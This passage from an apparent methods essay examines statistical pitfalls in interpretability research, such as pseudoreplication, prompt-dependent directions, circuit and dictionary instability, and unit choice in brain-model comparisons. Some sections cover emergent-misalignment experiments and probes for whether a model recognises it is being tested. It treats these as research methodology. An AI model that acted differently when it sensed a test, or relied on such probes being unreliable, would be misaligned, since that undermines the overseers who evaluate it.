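Treating related measurements as independent can also lead a researcher to claim too confidently that there is no effect. Nadaf gives an example from a test of whether misalignment can be separated from the ability to portray a bad character. Nadaf identified a direction for each, took the portrayal direction out of the misalignment direction, and removed what was left from the model. If the two were separable, this should have reduced misalignment much more than portrayal. It didn't, and the p-value for the difference was 0.43.

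A high p-value doesn't show that an effect is absent, because the experiment may have been too small to detect it. To claim that an effect is absent, a researcher has to decide beforehand what range of effects is too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within it. This is an equivalence test, and the range is the equivalence band. Nadaf set the band at 0.4 standard deviations in either direction and called a result that passed the test a "bounded absence".

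The misalignment test passed when Nadaf counted the sample in rows. With 195 rows, the interval ran from −0.334σ to 0.139σ, within ±0.4σ. The smallest effect the design could reliably detect was 0.335σ, also below 0.4σ.

But those 195 rows came from 75 prompts. The smallest detectable effect is proportional to 1/√n, so counting prompts instead of rows would multiply it by √(195/75), or about 1.6, and raise it to 0.54σ. The true increase may be smaller because the comparison also uses 120 rows from the portrayal test, which Nadaf doesn't group. Even so, Nadaf reports that the detectable effect exceeds the band at the prompt level and that the confidence interval extends beyond the band. Nadaf can still report finding no difference, but can't rule out a difference of 0.4σ or more.

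Pseudoreplication makes negative conclusions look better supported than they are, just as it makes positive findings look more significant. This matters for safety research because many of its useful conclusions are negative, such as that an intervention does no damage or that a monitored model shows no sign of deception.

### Directions change with the prompts that define them

The prompts discussed so far were used to test a direction or feature that a researcher already had. Researchers also use prompts to find directions, so the choice of prompts can affect the result in another way.

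Noël examines directions that are supposed to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. To construct one, a researcher averages the model's activations over prompts that announce a test and subtracts the average over prompts that suggest ordinary use. The researcher then checks how well the direction separates 400 other texts, and treats the result as a score for the model. Two published studies used such scores to examine whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and reported opposite trends.

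Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, then combined each of the first six with each of the second to make 36 pairs. The task text was identical within each pair. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair, a range that includes both published results. The correlation was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

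A correlation across four models can easily take either sign by chance, so the range alone is not strong evidence. But when Noël calculated each pair's trend from two separate halves of the 400 texts, the trends agreed closely (a reliability of 0.87), so the differences between pairs are not just noise from the choice of texts. Both halves used the same four models, though, so this agreement doesn't show that a pair would have the same trend in four other models. Noël also repeated the experiment with six Qwen3 models and four OLMo 2 models, and again found correlations of both signs in each family.

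The directions also depended heavily on the wording of the pair. Two directions that Noël built from the same pair but different task texts were practically identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees. A researcher who checked the direction only by resampling task texts would conclude it was almost perfectly stable.

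To find out how many prompts a comparison of models needs, Noël uses a coefficient from educational testing, where examiners have a similar problem with pupils, questions and markers:

Eρ² = σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_mw²/k + σ_mi²/n + σ_res²/(kn))

Here σ_m² is the true variance between models, k is the number of prompt pairs, and n is the number of separate sets of texts. The terms σ_mw² and σ_mi² measure how much the differences between models change from one prompt pair or set of texts to another, and σ_res² is the remaining variance. The coefficient would be 1 if the scores ranked the models without error. It was 0.018 with one prompt pair and one set of texts. Adding texts could raise it to at most 0.021, whereas adding prompt pairs could raise it to 0.541.

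Noël estimates that about nine pairs of prompts would reach the conventional standard of 0.80, but only if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. All these figures are rough because the main estimates come from four models. Across the three model families, the coefficient for a single pair ranged from 0.012 to 0.263, and even the highest value is far too low to compare models using one pair.

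### Circuits change too, but their function may not

A circuit is a set of connections between a model's components that seems to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually find one by measuring how much each connection affects the output over a set of prompts and keeping those with the largest effects. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much the resulting circuit depends on the prompts, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three simple language tasks.

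The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no shared connections. In one test, they made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement and searched for the circuit in each. The average overlap was 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

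Resampling is meant to imitate collecting new data, so it is surprising that it changed the circuits more than new data did. This may be because a resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, with some repeated, so it is less varied than a new one. The averages also aren't strictly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the prompts in one of the three tasks. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

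Changing the method had larger effects. In one task, two ways of estimating the importance of connections in Llama gave circuits with an overlap of 0.07. The circuits had only six and nine connections, and they shared one out of 14 distinct connections. When circuits are this small, a few borderline decisions about which connections to include can make the overlap very low.

Mahale's grid covers a wider range of choices. It combines settings for the search method, the way of disabling connections, the measure of success and the circuit size with two versions of the prompts and five random selections of them. Mahale planned 18,480 combinations for one task in GPT-2 small. One of the seven search methods failed to run, which left 15,840, and 7,561 of these produced a usable circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour is located and how many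 components it involves. Pairs of combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

However, the prompts had little to do with this. Fixing the version of the prompts reduced the 73% by less than one percentage point, and fixing the random selection reduced it by about 0.1, while fixing the measure of success reduced it by 14. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Noël's results, because Mahale's grid has only two versions of the prompts, both for the same narrow task, while Noël deliberately wrote very different ones. How much prompts matter depends on how widely the researcher varies them, which is another reason to define the kind of prompt before sampling from it.

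Two circuits with different connections may also do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a task in which a model has to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. They divided words into four groups by how common they are and added a mixed group for comparison. They extracted three circuits per group from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total, using a newly drawn set of words each time.

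The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but repeated searches within one group also gave different connections that performed the same function. Circuits from one group worked on the others, and a core that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Without the repeated searches, Makou and colleagues might have mistaken ordinary variation between searches for a difference in how the model copies common and rare words.

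Mahale tested for the same pattern but did not find it. Two of Mahale's circuits agreed on which examples they got right hardly more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two studies' results probably differ because Makou and colleagues kept the search settings fixed for each model and checked that the circuits performed well, whereas many of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections and were right about half the time. In both studies, a list of connections from one search is weak evidence about the mechanism. A claim that certain connections are sufficient for a task can still be well supported if they also work on new prompts.

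### Training runs as the sample

The random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, so a different seed gives a different model. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about the training method has to treat the seeds as a sample.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, shows why one seed can be enough for some conclusions and not for others. Trott looked for attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that attend to the previous token. The study covered four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained with nine seeds and saved at 16 points during training.

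These heads appeared after around 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, in all four model sizes. But in the smallest models, they were in layer 3 in some training runs and layer 4 in others. A researcher with only one run could have reported both the time and the layer with equal confidence, but only the time would have held across the other runs.

Trott also compared the development of these heads between every pair of models. The correlation averaged 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Comparing pairs introduces a new source of pseudoreplication, because each of the 36 models appears in 35 of the 630 pairs. Trott's regression treats the pairs as independent, so its standard errors are probably too small. Mahale avoided this problem by resampling whole analyses instead of pairs of analyses.

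Nadaf's study has a similar issue with layers. Three models that other researchers had trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice all changed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random changes. The units of analysis for this result are 24 layers. They show that the agreement extends through much of the model, but the evidence that training on bad advice generally has this effect comes from three trained models, all based on the same original model.

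The standard method for combining seeds and test items is the multi-bootstrap, introduced by the MultiBERTs project (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2022). Many researchers had drawn conclusions about BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, from a single set of weights. The project trained 25 versions with different seeds. In each round of the multi-bootstrap, a researcher draws as many training runs as there are in the data, with replacement, and separately draws test items in the same way. The researcher then recalculates the result from every combination of a drawn run and a drawn item. The standard deviation of the results over thousands of rounds estimates the standard error.

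Drawing runs and items separately keeps the crossed structure of the data. If a particular seed produced an unusual model, all of its results enter or leave the resample together, and the same applies to an unusual test item. In the invented example at the start of this section, ten training runs with 200 prompts each would reduce the standard error for a conclusion about the training method from 0.148 to 0.056. No number of prompts could achieve that with one run. The bootstrap needs more than a handful of runs, though, because with three it underestimates the variance between runs by a third on average.

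Nadaf tested whether bad advice does more harm when it covers several fields, keeping the total amount of bad advice the same and measuring how much training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers. Training on four fields together raised it by 12.6 nats (units of natural logarithm) more than merging four separately trained models did. This is a difference between trained models, and resampling prompts can't show how much it would change if someone trained them again. Nadaf therefore estimated the variance between seeds from the models that had several training runs, assumed it was the same for the others, and added it to the variance between prompts. This took less compute than training every model several times.

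The standard deviation between seeds was only 0.21 nats, while the confidence interval for the difference ran from 9.3 to 16.0 nats, so the choice of prompts mattered much more than the seed. That won't be true of every measurement. Nadaf's seeds only affected a short period of additional training from the same starting weights, whereas each of Trott's models was trained separately from scratch.

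### What a study of one model can claim

Trott separates research that describes an individual case from research that looks for general laws, and thinks interpretability mostly aims for general laws. But describing a single case can be worthwhile. If millions of people use a model, knowing how it works is useful even if no other model works the same way. For this purpose, the model is the whole population, and a large and varied sample of prompts is enough.

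One model can also show that something is possible, or refute a claim about all models. Nadaf's experiment shows that removing a subspace during training can prevent emergent misalignment in at least one case. Estimating how often this would work would require a sample of models.

A representative sample of trained models is hard to get. Companies usually release one training run per model, and their models differ in size, architecture and training data all at once. Trott adds that the available models reflect particular research and commercial interests, so they don't represent all the models that someone could train. Testing a finding on five well-known models helps check whether it is peculiar to one of them, but those five aren't a random sample of language models.

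Nadaf limits the conclusions to one model, one size and one method of additional training. The other evidence that Nadaf cites is mixed. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that removing a similar subspace reduced misalignment in two models of other sizes, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) mostly could not reproduce emergent misalignment itself across open-weight models.

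## When can features or attention heads be counted as a sample?

A single trained model has thousands of features and hundreds of attention heads. Whether their number can be used as n depends on the research question. If a researcher wants to know whether a feature's activation changes with the prompt, the prompts are the units of analysis and the activation is an outcome. If the researcher wants to know whether one class of features differs from another within a fixed model, the features are the units.

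Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) treated parts of the model as outcomes in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They gave seven models 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. For every number in a model's activation vectors, at every layer, they ran a t-test between the two kinds of sentence, then kept the 1% of numbers with the largest t. GPT2-XL has 76,800 such numbers, but testing them all doesn't make the sample larger, because n in each test is the number of sentences. It does increase the risk of false positives, which needs its own correction.

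Many questions involve samples of both features and texts. Suppose a researcher asks whether features that mark emotions change more than other features when a story's narrator becomes afraid. The researcher is comparing features, but has to estimate each feature's change from 40 story openings. Biologists have the same problem with sets of genes, and *Gene set analysis methods* distinguishes two kinds of test. A self-contained test examines whether a set of genes changes at all, while a competitive test examines whether the set changes more than the genes outside it.

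### Why features are not independent

All the features in a dictionary are computed from the same activation vector. The smallest *Gemma Scope* dictionaries have 16,384 features. Before a threshold sets most of the feature values to zero, at most 2,304 of them can vary independently, and the rest are weighted sums of those.

Features also occur together in text. If one of the 40 openings describes a funeral, it may activate features for death, ceremonies and sadness. The estimated changes for all three then depend on how the model happens to treat that opening, so their errors are correlated.

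Features also depend on one another because of how a dictionary divides up content. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe two known patterns. In feature splitting, several specific features in a large dictionary replace one feature of a smaller dictionary, so the sample size would grow with the dictionary. In feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one in some of the cases the general one should cover. For example, a feature for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because another feature already marks that word. Many recent dictionaries also use the TopK rule, which keeps only the k largest feature values at each token, so one feature can join those k only if another drops out.

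The correlation between two features can be tiny. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) compared features' activations on the same tokens. The median correlation between a feature and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary was at most 0.03, even though their directions were relatively close. Thousands of correlations this small can still add up to a large error if the features are treated as independent.

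### What a correlation of 0.01 does to 2,000 features

Suppose a researcher measures how much each of 2,000 features changes between the "calm" and "afraid" conditions. The average change is 0.02, and the standard deviation across features is 0.30. If the features were independent, the standard error would be 0.30/√2,000, or 0.0067. That gives t = 2.98 and a p-value of about 0.003.

However, the researcher estimated all 2,000 changes from the same 40 openings. If the estimation errors have an average correlation of 0.01, and nearly all the spread between features is estimation error, the design effect is 1 + 1,999 × 0.01, or about 21. The standard error grows by a factor of about 4.6, the square root of the design effect, and t falls to 0.65.

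| Average correlation | Design effect | Effective number of features | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 2.98 | 0.003 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 667 | 1.72 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 21 | 95 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 101 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

With a correlation of 0.01, the effective number of features cannot exceed 100, so using all 16,384 features in the dictionary would hardly help. The correction would be smaller if some of the spread reflected real differences between features. If those differences made up half the variance, the design effect would be 11 and t would be 0.90.

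Researchers can avoid this error without estimating the correlation by first averaging the 2,000 changes within each opening, which leaves 40 numbers with the same overall mean of 0.02. An opening that raises many features at once also raises its own average, so the spread of the 40 averages already includes the dependence between features. Researchers can also rearrange the condition labels of whole prompts and recompute the average each time. *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* describes the equivalent method for genes, but notes that it performs poorly with about seven or fewer samples per group because so few rearrangements exist.

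Correlations in real gene data are often higher than 0.01. *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue* (2026) estimates them in three datasets. A set of 611 transcripts had an average correlation of 0.020 and carried as much information as about 46 independent transcripts. Another set of 1,538 had an average correlation of 0.185 and carried only as much as 5.4 independent transcripts, although that estimate rests on little data and may be too pessimistic. The study reports that its transcript-level test isn't significant even where the effect is large.

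Its method, CAMERA, is a competitive test. *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* gives the formula, which simplifies to

t = (z̄_in − z̄_out) / (s × √([1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m + 1/(p − m)))

Here z̄_in and z̄_out are the average results for genes inside and outside the set, s is their pooled standard deviation, m is the number of genes in the set, p is the total number of genes and ρ is the average correlation within the set. The design effect applies only to the set. The default value of ρ is 0.01, according to *Transcriptional signatures of participant-derived neural progenitor cells and neurons*, so the invented example is not extreme for gene research.

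Comparing two classes of features can remove some of the dependence. If every pair of features had the same correlation ρ, the shared error would cancel. With m features in one class and p − m in the other, the variance of the difference between the class means would be σ²(1 − ρ)(1/m + 1/(p − m)), which is less than for independent features. The shared error does not fully cancel when correlation is stronger within a class than between classes. For example, a gloomy opening may raise most features for negative emotions and leave punctuation features unchanged. If 100 emotion features have an extra correlation of 0.05 with each other, their average is only about as precise as the average of 17 independent features.

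Correcting for correlation can make a test miss true effects. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* applied CAMERA, which makes this correction, to seven datasets in which a test that assumed independent genes had found both a true effect and a false one. CAMERA removed the false effect in all seven but missed the true one in two.

### Shuffling heads within layers

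Some comparisons between components hardly depend on prompts. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, studied retrieval heads, which are attention heads that copy information from far back in a text. Bayram found them by hiding a random passphrase in long passages from old books and recording which heads attended to it when the model had to repeat it. By this test, between 4% and 9% of the heads in each of four models were retrieval heads.

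Bayram then compared the "utility" of retrieval heads with that of other heads. Utility measures the size of the weights that produce a head's query, the vector it uses to search earlier tokens. Utility is fixed for a given model, so the prompts affect only which heads count as retrieval heads.

In LLaMA-2-7B, retrieval heads averaged 0.47 standard deviations higher in utility than other heads. An ordinary t-test that treats all 1,024 heads as independent gives p = 0.000007. But heads in the same layer receive the same inputs, so Bayram used a permutation test that shuffles the labels only within layers. If a layer has three retrieval heads, the test labels three of its heads at random as retrieval heads. It does this in every layer, recalculates the difference in utility, and repeats this 10,000 times. The difference was at least as large as the real one in 43% of the shuffles, so p = 0.43.

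(The ordinary p-value is smaller than these figures suggest. With 42 retrieval heads and 982 others, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would normally give about 0.003. Bayram may have used a t-test that allows unequal variances, which would explain the gap if retrieval heads vary less than the others.)

Bayram doesn't give ordinary p-values for the other three models. The results below are from the within-layer test, averaged over three sets of passages. The last column is the correlation between utility and retrieval score after removing differences between layers.

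| Model | Heads | Retrieval heads | Difference in standard deviations | p (within-layer test) | Correlation within layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,024 | 42 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 47 | 0.07 | 0.9998 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 59 | −0.49 | 0.0003 | −0.21 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1,024 | 87 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.18 |

Bayram describes the LLaMA-2 result as pseudoreplication, but the within-layer test also changes the question from whether retrieval heads differ from other heads to whether they differ from other heads in their own layer. Suppose two layers have 32 heads each. The first has an average utility of 10 and two retrieval heads, and the second has an average utility of 12 and eight retrieval heads. Even if retrieval heads are typical of their layers, they average 11.6 and the other heads average 10.9. A t-test across all 64 heads could detect that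 difference, which comes entirely from where the retrieval heads are. Shuffling within layers preserves the difference, so the observed result looks unremarkable beside the shuffled ones.

This may also explain the strange p-value of 0.9998 for LLaMA-3.1. If the labels had no relation to utility, all p-values would be about equally likely, so 0.9998 is as surprising as 0.0002. The test gives small p-values for differences in both directions, so it probably compares absolute differences. In that case, nearly every shuffle gave a larger difference than the real labels did. This could happen if retrieval heads are mostly in high-utility layers but have lower utility than the other heads in those layers, so that the two effects cancel. The negative correlation within layers fits this explanation. Measuring each difference from the average shuffled difference, instead of from zero, would reveal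 such an effect.

Heads can also depend on each other within a layer. In Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, groups of heads share some weights. Bayram found that fewer than 4% of the groups with any retrieval heads consisted entirely of them. Retrieval heads probably still cluster to some extent. In one Qwen run, 58 retrieval heads fell into 27 groups, whereas 58 heads chosen at random from the whole model would fall into about 47. Some of this clustering may reflect which layers the heads are in.

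Bayram measured all 1,024 attention heads in LLaMA-2, so they aren't a sample from a larger population of heads. The p-value compares the real labels with random labels in the same model. The three sets of passages gave similar differences, which shows that the results don't depend much on the chosen text, but using more passages doesn't increase the number of models. For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is four models. Bayram argues that the opposite results in Qwen and OLMo count against a universal rule but can't show what determines the direction. The study has a single author, and nobody has independently replicated it.

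### Random components as a reference

Another way to judge a set of components is to compare it with random sets. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) did this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* for six published circuits, two of which researchers had built into models by hand. In one test, they removed a circuit and measured how much the model's output on the task changed. They then did the same for each of 100 random circuits of the same size. A circuit passed if the data supported the claim that removing it changes the output more than removing at least 90% of random circuits does. For p to fall below 0.05, removing the circuit has to change the output more than removing at least 96 of the 100 random circuits does.

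The result depended on where the random circuits came from. When Shi and colleagues drew them only from connections outside the published circuit, all four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models passed. When they drew from the whole model, the circuit for completing Python documentation failed. A random circuit from the whole model can include some of the published circuit's own connections, and removing even a few of these may disrupt the task. Drawing from outside the circuit is therefore suitable for showing that the circuit matters more than the rest of the model, but a researcher has to draw from the whole model to claim that removing randomly chosen connections would rarely do as much damage.

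The 100 random circuits are a sample of the possible circuits within one model. Drawing more of them gives a more precise estimate of how the published circuit ranks, but it doesn't test the published circuit on new prompts or in another model.

A random set is a fair reference only if it resembles the real set in everything except the property being tested. Shi and colleagues built their random circuits from complete paths between input and output, because isolated connections would do nothing. When testing which parts of retrieval heads matter, Bayram took the control heads from the same layers. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared two classes of features that differed in how often they were active. They removed four times as many features from the class that was active less often, so that fewer activations alone couldn't explain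 its smaller effect.

The reference should also go through the same selection process. Kryvosheieva and colleagues split their sentence pairs in half and chose the top 1% of numbers in each half. The two selections overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the grammatical phenomenon, whereas two random selections would overlap by 1%. But some numbers might be selected in both halves just because their values are unusually large or variable. To check this, the researchers took only grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and ran the selection again. The overlap was 1.03%, so those properties can't explain the original result.

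Setting the selected numbers to zero reduced accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, ranging from 20.9 in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek. Setting a random 1% to zero reduced it by an average of 1.7 points. Unlike the shuffled labels, the random sets were not matched for size or variability, so this comparison is weaker evidence that grammar distinguishes the selected numbers.

If the claim is that a model learned something in training, a randomly initialised model is a better reference than random components from the trained model, which aren't enough. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They asked another language model to describe the features, then scored how well the descriptions predicted where each feature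 was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random models. Finding convincing descriptions for a hundred features therefore doesn't show that the model learned a hundred concepts.

### Do the same features appear in another dictionary?

To measure how much a dictionary depends on its random seed, researchers usually compare each feature with the most similar one in a dictionary trained with another seed. They count the two as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. The share of features with a match varies a lot.

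| Study | Model and dictionary | What counts as reappearing | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | Encoder and decoder directions both match in one other dictionary | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 features | The same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features | Decoder direction matches in at least 95% of 95 others | 52% |
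| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 8,192 features, k = 64 | Decoder direction matches in both of two others | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | The same, k = 256 | The same | 3% |

The studies use different models and criteria, so the percentages are not directly comparable. All three gave the dictionaries the same data in the same order, which probably made the dictionaries more alike than fully independent runs would have. The 3% is partly due to inactive features. With k = 256, only 21% of the features were active at least 100 times in 1.3 million tokens, and about 16% of those were stable.

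Training settings explain some of the variation. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement with larger dictionaries and higher k, and more with longer training. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8% of features almost never reappeared, even with training on up to 10 billion tokens. An older type of dictionary, which penalises large feature values instead of fixing how many features stay active, was much more stable, with 81% of features reappearing in nearly every run, but it reproduced the model's activations less accurately.

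A feature that fails to reappear isn't necessarily noise, because two dictionaries can cover the same plane with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features also lay in a region that stayed similar across seeds, even though the individual directions changed.

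Suppose a researcher finds that one dictionary's 60 features for fear change more than its other 16,324. A second dictionary might divide the same content into 35 features or 90, with different correlations between them. A p-value from the first dictionary can support a claim about that dictionary. If the claim is about how the model represents fear, the researcher should repeat the whole comparison in several dictionaries and check how much the result varies.

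This works only if the seeds are different. Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that the team had used the same seed for every dictionary in the original *Gemma Scope*, so similar features in two of those dictionaries may partly reflect their shared starting point.

Training several dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict which features were stable from a single run. Their method used six statistics, including how often a feature is active and how close its nearest neighbours are. With k = 64, it ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% using activity frequency alone. Having close neighbours was the best single predictor.

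Keeping only the stable features wouldn't produce a representative sample, though. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features are active more often and are more likely to mark phrases or broad meanings, while unstable ones more often respond to word fragments and punctuation. Removing the unstable ones would therefore change the kinds of features studied.

### Thousands of cells from a few donors

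Biologists faced a similar problem when they began to measure gene activity in individual cells. One blood sample can yield thousands of cells, each with measurements of thousands of genes. If a researcher compares patients with healthy people, the genes are outcomes, like features, and the people are the units, like prompts. But many popular methods treated every cell as an independent observation.

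In *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, Squair and colleagues (2021) simulated cells from several biological replicates, randomly labeled some replicates "control" and the others "treatment", and tested every gene for a difference. Methods that treated cells as independent found hundreds of differences, even though there was no treatment effect.

These methods underestimated the variance, as did the test that counted responses in the steering example. They were especially likely to produce false results for highly active genes, and the same may be true for features that are active on many tokens. Language model researchers can run the same check by randomly splitting prompts from one condition into two groups and counting how many features appear to differ.

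The simplest solution is to add up each gene's counts over all cells of one type from the same donor, then compare the donors' totals. Biologists call this pseudobulk analysis, because the totals resemble the older "bulk" measurements of whole tissue samples. Squair and colleagues could test it on real data as well as simulations. One of them recalls in *Hiding in plain sight* (2024) that they found 18 published experiments with both single-cell and bulk measurements of the same kinds of cells, and examined how well 14 methods reproduced the bulk results. Pseudobulk methods did best. *edgeR v4* (2025), the paper on a widely used software package, recommends them when an experiment has several replicates.

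Biologists have disagreed about whether to analyse individual cells with a mixed model, which includes a separate term for each donor, or to combine each donor's cells, an approach called pseudobulk. In 2021, Zimmerman and colleagues showed that treating cells as independent was inadequate and favoured mixed models over pseudobulk. Murphy and Skene (2022), in *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, agreed that cells should not be treated as independent but objected to the simulations and to how the methods were scored. When they corrected both and reran the analysis, pseudobulk performed best. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions* (2022) compared 18 methods and found that both approaches reduced false discoveries, but pseudobulk performed better overall.

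Tests on individual cells are still common. *Redistribution of peripheral blood immune cell subsets and remodeling of intercellular communication* (2026), a study of the inflammatory disorder Behçet's disease, uses them as a "discovery screen" to find candidate genes. It then adds a pseudobulk analysis by donor and checks its main findings in two separate datasets with one measurement per person.

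## Should comparisons with people count brain parcels or participants?

If a study's conclusion is about people in general, the participants are the units of analysis. Parcels can be the units if the question is how an effect varies over the cortex of the people in the study, but the test must account for the similarity between neighbouring parcels. The choice of unit can change a p-value by dozens of orders of magnitude.

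### From activations to a brain score

Most studies that compare language models with brains use an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from the language model's activations. In the imagined experiment from the first section, 20 participants heard a ten-minute story while the scanner recorded 300 time points. To build an encoding model, the researcher gives the transcript to the language model and saves each word's activation vector at one layer.

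To put the words and the scans on a common timescale, the researcher then adds up the vectors of all words spoken between two scans, which leaves 300 vectors. Blood oxygen peaks about five seconds after nerve cells become active, so the researcher also has to delay the vectors. *Model-based analysis of brain activity reveals the hierarchy of language* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2021) enters each vector at five delays and uses regression to estimate a weight for each one. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) instead spreads each word's vector over time with a standard curve that peaks after five seconds.

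For each participant and parcel, the researcher then finds the weights w that minimise

Σ (y_t − w·x_t)² + λ‖w‖²

where y_t is the fMRI signal at time t and x_t is the delayed vector. The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. Without the penalty, a regression with 2,304 predictors could fit 270 training time points perfectly and learn nothing but noise. The researcher chooses λ using the training data alone.

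Finally, the researcher uses the weights to predict the signal at time points left out of the regression. The correlation between the predicted and measured signals is the brain score. Caucheteux and colleagues hold out each tenth of the recording in turn and average the ten correlations.

Sparse autoencoder features can replace the activation vectors, which lets researchers test what kind of content predicts brain activity. Guo and colleagues sorted the features of GPT-2 XL into types. At the best layer, all the features together had a brain score of 0.304, or about 9% of the variance in the signal, and the features for meaning alone had a score of 0.285. Scores are usually this low, partly because fMRI is noisy.

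### What each test supports

With 20 participants and 400 parcels, the researcher has 8,000 scores. Suppose one set of features scores an average of 0.010 higher than another. Averaging over participants leaves 400 differences, one per parcel, and averaging over parcels leaves 20, one per participant. Suppose both sets of differences have a standard deviation of 0.03.

The standard error across parcels is 0.03/√400 = 0.0015, so t is 6.7 and the p-value is below 10⁻⁹. The standard error across participants is 0.03/√20 = 0.0067, so t is 1.5 and the p-value is 0.15. Both results come from the same 8,000 numbers. The test across parcels shows whether the advantage is consistent over the cortex of these 20 people, and it would be valid only if parcels were independent. The test across participants shows whether 20 other people would probably have the advantage too.

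Neither test supports conclusions about other stories, because all 20 participants heard the same one. Clark made the same objection to studies of word lists.

| Units in the test | Conclusion it can support | What it can't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Time points in one person | This person's brain activity follows the model during this story | Other people and other stories |
| Parcels | The effect has a certain layout in these people's brains | Other people and other stories |
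| Participants | People from the same population would show the effect with these stories | Other stories |
| Stories | These people would show the effect with similar stories | Other people |
| Participants and stories together | Similar people would show it with similar stories | Different populations or kinds of text |

Caucheteux and colleagues treat participants as the unit of analysis. Their 305 participants each heard about two of 15 stories. For every participant and brain region, they calculated how well GPT-2's activations predicted the fMRI signal, then ran a Wilcoxon test (a rank-based alternative to the t-test) across participants. They repeated the test for each of 465 regions per hemisphere and corrected for the number of tests. The regions are outcomes, like the genes in the earlier sections, so a finer brain atlas wouldn't increase n.

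Caucheteux and colleagues aimed to reproduce a hierarchy that Lerner and colleagues had found in seven people in 2011, in which some brain regions track sounds and others track words, sentences or paragraphs. They labelled a region "word" if its score for words was significant and its score for sounds wasn't. They set the significance threshold at 10⁻³ for 75 participants who heard one seven-minute story, and at 10⁻²⁵ for all 305.

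The lower threshold was probably necessary because a sample of 305 makes even tiny correlations significant. With an ordinary threshold, many more regions would have passed the test for sounds and lost their "word" label. The map therefore depends partly on the sample size and the threshold, and a region may be labeled "word" even though its results for words and sounds hardly differ. Comparing each participant's word score directly with their sound score would avoid that problem.

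Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) also tested across participants in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* They compared three language models with versions further trained on images, using data from 52 people who read 148 sentences from five articles. Each person contributed one score per model for the whole cortex, and the test article was always one that the regression had not used. For one pair, the average difference was −0.0006, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0033 to 0.0022. The intervals for all three pairs fell within the ±0.01 that they treated as too small to matter.

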